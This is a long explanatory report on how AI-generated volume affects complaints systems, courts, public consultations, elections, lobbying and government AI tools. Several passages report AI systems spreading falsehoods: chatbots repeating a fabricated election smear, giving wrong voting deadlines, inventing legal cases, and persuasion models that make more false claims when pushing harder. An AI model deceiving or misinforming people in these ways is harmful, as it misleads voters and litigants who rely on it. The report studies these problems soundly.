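Complaints about English councils have risen quickly, but the cause is less clear. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* reports 27,625 complaints in the year to March 2026, up 33% after a 16% rise the year before. Complaints about benefits and tax grew by 65% and those about housing by 46%. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, blamed a growing gap between what residents expect and what councils provide, and did not mention AI. Cases in which a council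 had already dealt with the complaint properly grew by 20%, more slowly than total complaints, which is weak evidence against most of the new complaints being baseless.

The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from the year before. The Ombudsman attributes part of the rise to chatbots suggesting the office to people who wanted help, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). AI can therefore increase demand just by making people aware that a procedure exists. The office opened only 19% more inquiries, 492 in total, so the share of complaints that led to one fell from about 18% to 14%. Either more people were complaining to the wrong place, or the office had too few staff to pursue the same share of complaints.

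The UK government received a record 94,526 freedom of information requests in 2025, up from 83,041 in 2024 (Markson 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). The total is a poor measure of AI's effect because the Ministry of Defence had been moving millions of service records to the National Archives, which greatly increased requests there. Requests to government departments alone rose by 21%, to 46,545. In *Asking for more*, Rosenbaum thinks AI was probably one cause of this rise.

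That growth soon slowed. Departments received only about 2% more requests in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Requests to all the bodies it monitors fell by 10%, mainly because far fewer people wrote to the National Archives. Officials refused 158 of the 20,592 requests as vexatious and 50 as repeated, or 1% altogether. But requests that aren't vexatious can still waste officials' time, and another 2,010 were too unclear to answer. A rise in that number would be a warning sign, because the UK's information regulator says AI-written requests often need clarification.

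The length of documents may become a bigger problem than their number. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. The service said financial firms were seeing similar trends, which it called an "emerging risk" but "not yet a major operational issue" for the sector.

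Consumer complaints in the United States are harder to interpret because the government changed the system for handling them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about banks and lenders, but Georgetown Law says the Trump administration gutted that programme in 2025. Some people who would have complained there may have sued instead, so complaints could fall and lawsuits rise even if the number of grievances stayed the same.

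Mass comments on proposed rules were a problem before modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Many used the same template, which makes comments easier to group and set aside, but AI can word each one differently.

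Agencies have to respond to significant points in the comments but don't have to count them as votes. A thousand versions of one argument therefore need not change a decision, but someone still has to establish that they make the same argument. AI could also help a small firm explain in technical detail how a rule would harm it, which officials need to know. The evidence on recent comments is much thinner than the evidence on lawsuits, and it is too early to tell whether the extra work or the better information will have the larger effect.

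### Unmet need or noise

There is a good case that cheap filing helps democracy, since a right does little to restrain officials if people can't afford to use it. The federal court in Vermont used to receive about 45 cases a year from people representing themselves, and in fiscal year 2024 it received 1,121. Nearly all the increase came from immigrants who asked the court to order the US immigration agency to decide applications it had delayed, sometimes for two years or more. A widely shared Reddit guide explained how to draft the lawsuit with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and pay a lawyer $150 to check it. Shah and Levy consider these cases legitimate because each person had a real application and a specific complaint about the delay.

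These applicants could not vote in US elections, and many could not have paid a lawyer to run a full case. AI gave them a way to pressure a government agency that didn't depend on their work or their taxes. The gain might be smaller than it looks if the agency moves people who sue to the front of the queue, because everyone else would then wait longer.

Some people benefit even if they lose, because they get a hearing and the agency has to answer them. Others need help to make a complaint at all. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* tells public bodies that AI can help vulnerable people put their complaint into words.

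But the poorest people may not be the main users. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se plaintiffs who received a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Because the number of pro se plaintiffs grew so much, his figures still imply about 30% more people with waivers filed each quarter. Poorer people therefore seem to have gained some access to the courts, but people who could pay the fee gained more.

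Companies can also use cheap filing against ordinary people. Georgetown Law cites evidence that corporate filers use AI in state courts, especially to collect debts. Some debt collectors sue in bulk and win by default when people don't respond. If AI makes each lawsuit almost free, collectors can profitably sue over smaller and more doubtful debts.

Overload can weaken democracy even if every new claim is valid. Courts that handle disputes over wages and loans also hear challenges to unlawful government decisions, and delay usually helps whoever benefits from the status quo. A government that has wrongly closed a newspaper, for example, gains from every month the owner waits for a hearing.

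The extra filings could reflect unmet need or noise, and telling which requires knowing how many are valid as well as how many there are. Suppose an ombudsman receives 1,000 complaints and upholds 300, then receives 1,330 the next year. If it upholds 400 of those, the new complaints are about as sound as the old ones. If it still upholds only 300, either the extra complaints were baseless or the staff no longer had time to find the valid ones.

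Researchers could tell these apart by asking experts to judge a random sample of complaints from before and after ChatGPT's release, without telling them the date or the result. Courts could help by recording the staff hours each case takes and settlement amounts. They could also follow recent cases to the end, since those that finish within six months may not be typical.

A randomised trial would best show whether AI itself makes the difference. Researchers could recruit people with similar legal problems, offer some of them a purpose-built chatbot, and compare how many in each group file and how many obtain something they were entitled to. State courts would be the most useful place for the trial because they handle more than 90% of US civil cases and their typical filing fee, about half the federal one, does less to discourage weak claims.

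## Elections, lobbying and public debate when arguments are cheap

Voters and politicians have limited time to read and listen. Representation depends on voters learning what candidates propose and on politicians learning what voters want. Both have long required a lot of paid work by canvassers, copywriters, lobbyists and lawyers. If AI does that work for a few cents, it could change what voters believe, what politicians think voters believe, or whose expertise ends up in the law.

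### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The largest experiments come from overlapping teams led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

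Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, roughly 40% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which suggests that fears about individually targeted messages are exaggerated. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but they also made more mistakes. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

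These results don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

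| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from the volume of claims it can make. That advantage may not extend to doorstep canvassing or televised debates.

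Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

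Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the cause, but most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents.

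None of these experiments measured how people voted. The participants were paid, and signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than switching parties.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-generated ads on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 of them. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas,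 won despite an ad that showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

The ads may have had some effect despite that record. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and polls had predicted a Democratic victory. The ads were also often deliberately absurd. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told Connecticut Public that by 2028 viewers will not be able to tell AI ads from others.

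AI can make an ad for very little money, yet campaigns still paid millions to get people to see the ads. Cheap production therefore helps a poor campaign less if it can't afford to buy attention. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that it will be hard to use AI to change public opinion durably at scale.

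The midterms were a poor test of the conversational persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments, because an ad can't answer a viewer's objections. Some campaigns reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but the ad figures don't measure how well that works.

### Making a few people look like many

People can also use AI to influence politics by misleading others about what the public thinks. Suppose 1,000 residents post about a planned bus lane, 700 in favour and 300 against. One opponent then creates 600 fake accounts that each post once against it. The count is now 900 to 700 against, and a councillor who reads the posts may drop a popular plan. As with mass comments on proposed rules, AI can word each post differently, and it can give each account its own life story. If the councillor learns that many accounts are fake but can't tell which, she may ignore all the posts,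 including those from the 700 real supporters.

Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, looked for such accounts in six midterm races between 31 August and 19 October. UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* reports that Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on four platforms and classified 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated. About one in nine posts showed signs of inauthentic activity. On X, however, real users received 99.8% of all views, so the fake accounts there had little reach.

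People operated some of the accounts by hand, so the count does not measure AI use. Cyabra could not say who ran the accounts and found no evidence that they changed any votes. The company also has a commercial interest in finding fake accounts.

In the race for governor of Georgia, bots wrote one in four replies to the posts of two candidates, Rick Jackson and Keisha Lance Bottoms. Even if few voters saw those replies, they could mislead campaign staff who read them to judge the public mood. A candidate for governor can check that impression against opinion polls, but a town council or school board rarely has any. Imitating voters may therefore do more harm in local politics than in national elections, though there is little evidence on this yet.

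Foreign governments had similar trouble finding an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles, CNA reports. A Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts on X, but it also targeted Israel and the coming French elections. Investigators caught these operations, but ones that reach real voters through private messages are much harder to find.

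Chatbots may spread fake material to more people. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes it as Russia-linked and probably AI-generated. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked about the claim, Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The tools cited fact-checkers when AFP tested them later. A false story posted on the eve of an election could mislead voters before chatbots begin citing fact-checks of it.

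Safeguards may partly explain why the midterms were quiet. OpenAI opened an election monitoring centre on 29 October, and Anthropic set up its first. But Myers explains in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that social media companies had cut the teams that police disinformation, and the Trump administration had dismantled the government's own teams. Much of the remaining protection is voluntary, and companies could withdraw it before the next election.

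Fakes can do harm without changing an election result. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that election results can't show a gradual loss of trust. This might happen just because people expect fakes, even if hardly anyone sees one.

### Lobbying when both sides pay less

Lobbyists influence laws partly by supplying expertise that legislators lack. A trade association can pay economists and lawyers to explain how each clause of a bill would affect its members, while a tenants' group may have one employee who reads bills in the evening. If AI makes that expertise cheap, the tenants' group will be able to afford more of it, but so will the trade association.

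Suppose a bill has 30 disputed clauses, and a good memo on one clause costs $10,000. A citizens' group with $50,000 can afford memos on only five clauses, while an industry association with $5 million can cover all 30 for $300,000. If AI cuts the price of a memo to $1,000, the citizens' group can also cover all 30, for $30,000. The association could still buy more memos, but a second memo on the same clause adds little, so the gap in written expertise almost disappears.

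The result is different if influence depends on volume. Suppose both sides spend their whole budgets on messages to voters, which cost $10 each. The citizens send 5,000 and the association sends 500,000. If the price falls to $1, they send 50,000 and 5 million. The citizens' share of the messages stays at about 1%, and voters receive ten times as many.

Rich interests can also spend what they save on things that AI doesn't make cheaper. After paying for its memos at the new price, the association has $4.97 million left for campaign donations, advertising and hiring former officials who know the committee's members. The citizens' group has enough left for a few train tickets and perhaps a small event. Cheap expertise therefore probably narrows the gap in technical arguments but barely changes the gap in access.

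Direct evidence on lobbying is scarce, and the closest evidence comes from campaigning. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claims that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third in the 2024 elections. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) also cites a survey in which most American political consultants said their firms used AI regularly. Professionals therefore seem to have adopted AI early, which would limit any head start for citizens' groups.

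Cheap AI could make legislators less dependent on lobbyists for drafting bills. Many US state legislators have few staff, and interest groups have long supplied them with ready-made bills. An AI system could read a 200-page draft overnight and flag an exemption that benefits a single company. But the lobbyist could run the same system on the draft first and reword the exemption until the system no longer flagged it.

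A rich group might also buy a more persuasive model than its opponents can afford. The 2025 experiments suggest that the advantage may be modest. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, and it became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. They estimated that training leading models with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion. They found larger differences between versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, so a company that kept a better training method to itself could still have an advantage.

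Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that the companies that build the leading models can also decide which positions those models will argue for, which would give the companies power even if every campaign had equal access. AI companies and their investors also lobby for their own interests. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reportedly spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator, in a congressional primary. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) says the fund targeted him because he had sponsored a state AI safety law. The fund used ordinary campaign money, but a company that also controlled how a popular chatbot described such a law would have a second way to fight it.

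### Deliberation and large consultations

AI can help people agree as well as argue. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues review several early trials in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* In one, Americans with opposing views on gun control chatted online while an AI suggested more polite ways to phrase their messages. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. When they did, the conversations felt better and participants showed more respect for each other's right to disagree. In another trial, an AI read people's private opinions and wrote a statement designed to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by people, and the process brought their views closer together.

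Such tools could make citizens' assemblies much cheaper. An assembly brings together a representative group to study an issue and make recommendations, and the cost of travel, rooms and trained facilitators limits how many a country can hold. AI might also make discussions more equal. In a trial with mixed groups in Afghanistan, adding an AI to the discussion widened the range of ideas that women contributed. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes Sharoff's argument that formal debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary, and that AI could help others turn their experience into arguments.

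These trials are encouraging, but they mostly tested whether people liked a conversation or a statement. They did not test whether the group made a better decision or whether a government acted on it. Participants in an experiment also have little to lose by compromising, unlike residents deciding whose neighbourhood gets a waste incinerator. Some of those residents would exaggerate their opinions to manipulate the AI.

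A government could also use AI to summarise consultations too large for officials to read. Suppose 10,000 people respond to a plan for a new footbridge, and 100 of them explain that the ramp is too steep for wheelchairs. A summary of the five most common themes would probably leave this out, although it may be the most useful point raised. If officials also read 200 responses chosen at random, they would find two that mention the ramp on average, with a 13% chance of finding none.

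Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that AI summaries can omit essential details or distort what people meant. They describe research on a more careful method, in which an AI writes a set of statements that must represent the range of opinion according to a formal rule. With ten statements, for example, the rule might guarantee one to any like-minded tenth of respondents. That would stop a majority from filling the whole summary, but the wheelchair users, at 1% of respondents, would be too few to be guaranteed a statement, so someone would still need to look for unusual points.

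### AI advisers for citizens

Politicians and companies have staff who read bills and warn them when one affects their interests. An AI adviser could do the same for anyone. It could follow a representative's votes, explain how a tax proposal would affect a particular household and draft a letter about it. Some researchers go further and suggest that AI could help people delegate their votes to others who share their views. Pournaras and colleagues include this idea in their survey of the field.

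People already use general chatbots for simpler political advice. AFP reports that two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship they had used AI tools to search for election information. A 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. That could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise look nothing up.

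However, chatbots still make mistakes that could cause someone to lose their vote. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven popular AI tools in October 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. On these questions Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done some of the testing through a developers' interface. The researchers said they had compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results.

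Another test, by the start-up Forum AI, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions. The two tests used different questions and ways of counting, so they don't give a single error rate. But both found many mistakes in the weeks before a vote, and election deadlines are among the easiest political facts to check.

Bias in a chatbot's answers would be harder to notice than a wrong date. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, participants' belief that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made. Political groups are also trying to influence what chatbots say. On the left, Run for Something has launched a service that tracks how AI models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. Its director told The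 Atlantic, as quoted by The Standard, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now."

An AI adviser helps citizens only if it serves their interests rather than those of its developer or the campaigns that supply it with information. Election authorities could reduce this risk by testing popular chatbots before each vote and publishing the results. Checking what they say about deadlines would be straightforward, but agreeing on what counts as a fair summary of a candidate's record would be much harder.

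### From experiments to elections

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the effect of political content depends on its reach as well as its persuasiveness. Suppose a campaign in a state with 5 million voters gets 2% of them, or 100,000 people, to chat with an AI for 14 minutes, the typical length in the debater experiments. Assume, generously, that each point of opinion change wins one vote per 100 conversations. The campaign would gain 12,900 votes if everyone voted straight away, but only 1,900 if they voted many months later. These gains, 0.26% and 0.04% of the electorate, would matter only in a close race, and a rival doing the same thing would cancel much of them.

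The real numbers could be lower still, because many people hold their party loyalties more firmly than their opinions on policy. It would also be hard to get even 2% of voters to have a long political conversation with a machine without paying them.

The petition results probably transfer better to real campaigns. A campaign already has its supporters' phone numbers, and many supporters are willing to reply. It can ask them for a donation or a few hours of volunteering on the spot, so it doesn't matter much if the effect fades within weeks. Getting supporters to vote is harder than getting them to sign something, but a campaign could measure the effect on turnout because US states record who voted. It could offer AI conversations to a random half of its supporters and compare turnout in the two halves.

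Voters come to popular chatbots on their own. If two in five of the 5 million voters asked one for election information, and a slight slant in its answers changed 1% of their votes, that would be 20,000 votes, more than the campaign gained under the generous assumption. No one has shown that any chatbot has had such an effect. But a small bias in a chatbot that millions of people consult could matter more than a very persuasive one that few people want to talk to, and an opposing campaign could not easily offset it.

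## How governments could use the same machines, and what stops them

Governments can use the same models that write complaints, comments and lobbying memos to read them. A government whose workload rises can ration access, use models for some of the reading, redesign the procedure so that fewer people have to write in, or leave the work to private providers. Any of these might keep an office running, but each burdens citizens in a different way.

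*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which a public service received more or longer submissions and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, usually with small steps such as guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14, and changed the procedure in 13. The sample leaves out surges that nobody publicly blamed on AI, so it doesn't show how common each response is overall. But Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to become the default, because an office can often raise a fee quickly, while rebuilding a service can take years.

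### Rationing access

In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking a case to an employment tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. Claims fell by about two-thirds. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they kept people from enforcing their rights, and noted that the share of successful claims had not risen. The fees had deterred people who were poor or had little to gain, whether or not their cases were good.

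A limit on the number of submissions can be fairer. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health restricted scientists to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers had ever applied more than six times in a year, so the rule did not affect most of them. A similar cap on benefit appeals would be much harsher, because someone who received seven wrong decisions in a year could appeal only six of them.

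Caps also don't limit the length of submissions. Schmitz and colleagues found longer or more complex submissions in 90% of their cases and a larger number of submissions in 60%. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. A page limit or a structured form would help more with length, although a person with a complicated case might struggle to fit it in.

Courts can also restrict individuals. US judges can order someone who keeps filing baseless lawsuits to get permission before filing another. In 1989 the Supreme Court told its clerk to reject one type of petition from Jessie McDonald unless he paid the fee. He had made 73 filings since 1971. Justice William Brennan objected that the court would save little time and might turn away a valid claim. Such orders work against a few known people, but they probably would not reduce the total number of complaints much, because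 Cohen-Sasson found that newcomers wrote most of the apparently AI-assisted ones.

Fines can also be too harsh on people without lawyers. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The same fine could ruin someone who represented themselves and trusted a chatbot.

Governments can also reduce what each successful claim pays. Schmitz and colleagues point out that Britain's welfare department bases its budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If 700,000 of a million eligible people claim a benefit of £2,000 a year, it costs £1.4 billion a year. If AI helped 950,000 people claim, the government would have to find another £500 million or cut each payment by about 26%. Some programmes are affordable only because many eligible people never apply, and AI could force politicians to say openly how much they want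 to spend.

### Machines that read for officials

The best-documented tools for handling large numbers of submissions are those that analyse responses to public consultations. Britain holds about 500 consultations a year, at an estimated cost of £20 million, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The government's tool, Consult, proposes a list of topics, merges duplicates, removes wording that takes a side and then matches each response to the topics, according to a public record from the technology department, DSIT.

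Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, Think Digital Partners (2025) reports. Extrapolating from early trials, the government estimates that using Consult widely would save 75,000 days of work a year. Even a much smaller saving would free many officials for other work.

Evaluators measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two rates:

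F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the tool's labels that the human reviewers agree with, and R is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. If reviewers attach a theme to 100 responses, and the tool attaches it to 90, of which 75 match, P is 83%, R is 75% and F1 is 0.79. Consult's F1 scores on the water review were 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers, according to the UK Government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Think Digital Partners quotes a more favourable comparison from the Cabinet Office, with 83% agreement with the tool and 55% between two human teams. On either measure, Consult seems to sort responses about as consistently as people do.

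The experts spent 22 hours on 50,000 responses, or 1.6 seconds each, so they must have checked the themes or a sample instead of reading everything. In an earlier Scottish trial, the median review took 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. At that speed, 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. The Scottish reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, which could mean that the tool was right or that people tend to accept an answer already on the screen.

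The Department for Transport tested a similar tool once against analysts who could not see its output and once with reviewers who could correct it. The tool was systematically less accurate at matching responses from some demographic groups to themes, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. The department doesn't give the models information about who wrote a response, but that can't remove the bias if it comes from differences in how groups write. Staff review every theme, so they should catch most missing ones, but they are less likely to notice that the tool has put one group's comments under the wrong theme.

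Software can also protect a consultation from manipulation. In October 2023 the UK health department received 118,756 responses to proposals on smoking and vaping, and officials excluded 90,835 as machine-generated. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that all but two of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions, but support would have been about 19% if every response had been counted. Officials caught the campaign because the responses came from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording, both of which a better-equipped campaign could avoid.

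Evidence on everyday casework is weaker. In a UK trial that ended in December 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Both results could be true if staff spent the saved time on work that nobody measured, or if they overestimated how much they saved.

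### Federal agencies in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt AI faster. If a system's output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, agencies must test the system first, keep people in charge and offer a way to appeal, though their senior AI officials can waive these rules. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, so it is hard to tell whether AI has added to the government's capacity or only replaced some of what it lost.

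ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had written an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued some contracts worth around $35,000 at $34 million. The department said its staff reviewed the results, but staff who know that their superiors want cancellations may not feel free to reject many of the tool's suggestions.

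### Asking people for less

Estonia avoids much of the reading by asking people to write less. Its agencies have exchanged data through a system called X-Road since 2001, and they are generally not supposed to ask for information that another agency already holds. The tax office fills in returns for people to check and confirm. Since 2019, parents who register a birth have been offered family benefits without having to apply, so people can't use chatbots to flood that service with longer applications.

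A secure digital identity also makes limits on submissions easier to enforce. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Chris Schmitz told Stokel-Walker (2026) that an obvious way to protect consultations would be to let every citizen say one thing. That would have stopped a campaign like the one on vapes, but it could also silence people who are afraid to give their names when they criticise an employer or the police.

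This design also has drawbacks. In 2017 a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards forced the government to suspend the cards' digital functions until their holders updated them. Linked databases could also help an abusive government find and punish its critics. Estonia lets people see which agencies have looked up their data, but that safeguard depends on courts and regulators that would act on a complaint.

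Larger countries would find it hard to copy Estonia quickly. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and built most of its systems after independence in 1991, so it had less old software to replace. In the 13 cases where Schmitz and colleagues recorded a redesign, all the changes were small, such as a Korean service that checks whether a case number is genuine. Databases can confirm facts such as a child's birth, but some disputes, such as how much pain someone feels when they walk, will always need a written account.

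### A fraud detector that changed little

A tool can work well without making a government more effective. For *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (2024), Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues trained a fraud detector on several years of tax returns from an Indian state. The detector was accurate, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on its results. The researchers kept a random group of firms off the inspection list to measure what inspectors' visits achieved. The visits did not significantly increase the number of fake registrations officials cancelled or the amount of tax they recovered.

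The model could flag fake firms accurately without inspections leading to more cancellations. If it flagged 200 firms and inspectors visited a random 100, they might find that 90 were fake. But if the department later cancelled 50 registrations among the firms visited and 50 among the other 100, the visits would not have increased cancellations. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute such failures to selection bias, a mismatch between the cases studied and the wider population, and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems.

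The money such a model brings in depends on four things:

revenue = firms flagged × share that are fake × share acted on × average sum recovered

If 60% of 1,000 flags are correct, and the state acts on 10% of those confirmed cases and recovers $5,000 each time, it collects $300,000. Raising accuracy to 90% increases this to $450,000. Acting on half the confirmed cases at 60% accuracy brings in $1.5 million. So the cheaper reform may be to write down who has to cancel a registration and by when.

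Choosing the right target also matters. IGC's *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?* reports that similar tools in India raised auditors' success rate in finding offenders by 15 percentage points, but this doesn't measure how much tax they collected. In Ecuador, officials used machine learning to investigate companies that had used fake firms' invoices and collected 81% more in additional taxes. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (2022) also found that pursuing fake firms' clients led to substantial tax recovery. Because the clients are real companies with bank accounts, officials may be able to recover tax from them even when the fake firm has nothing to seize.

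### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

If a machine's findings are wrong, acting on them is worse than ignoring them. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency looked for overpayments by comparing the fortnightly income that claimants had reported with annual figures from the tax office. The scheme, Robodebt, often divided a year's income equally between 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six therefore appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits. Claimants had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

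Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year; afterwards, the agency sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week. At that rate, an error that takes three years to correct affects about 50 times as many people.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and kept sending letters. It conceded only in November 2019, after a claimant named Deanna Amato sued. By then the scheme had raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission, set up after voters replaced the government, condemned the scheme in 2023.

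The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The model it used to choose claims for checking treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Harsh enforcement was also part of the problem, as officials often made parents repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, such as a missing document. The highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later.

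Neither outcome was catastrophic in the sense used here, because journalists, courts and members of parliament eventually forced both governments to stop. Better AI would not necessarily have made them stop sooner. A modern system could have read the payslips, but Australia's agency carried on even after a ruling that its method was wrong.

### What slows governments down

Procurement is often the first obstacle. A public body usually has to describe what it wants, invite bids and be able to defend its choice. This takes time, and AI companies may have replaced the model the body tested by the time it signs a contract. The $1 offers to US agencies avoided much of this delay, but an agency can't tell from a first-year price what it will pay once its staff rely on the product.

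Even after a government buys an AI system, poor data can limit how well it works. IGC surveyed 25 tax administrations in Commonwealth countries and found that half of those responding used AI to detect fraud, but it warns that results depend heavily on the quality of their records. Public bodies also need examples to test a system against. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes how hard it is to evaluate a chatbot when an agency has no collection of past questions with good answers. A company might add a disclaimer and launch anyway, but a wrong answer from the state can cause someone to lose a benefit.

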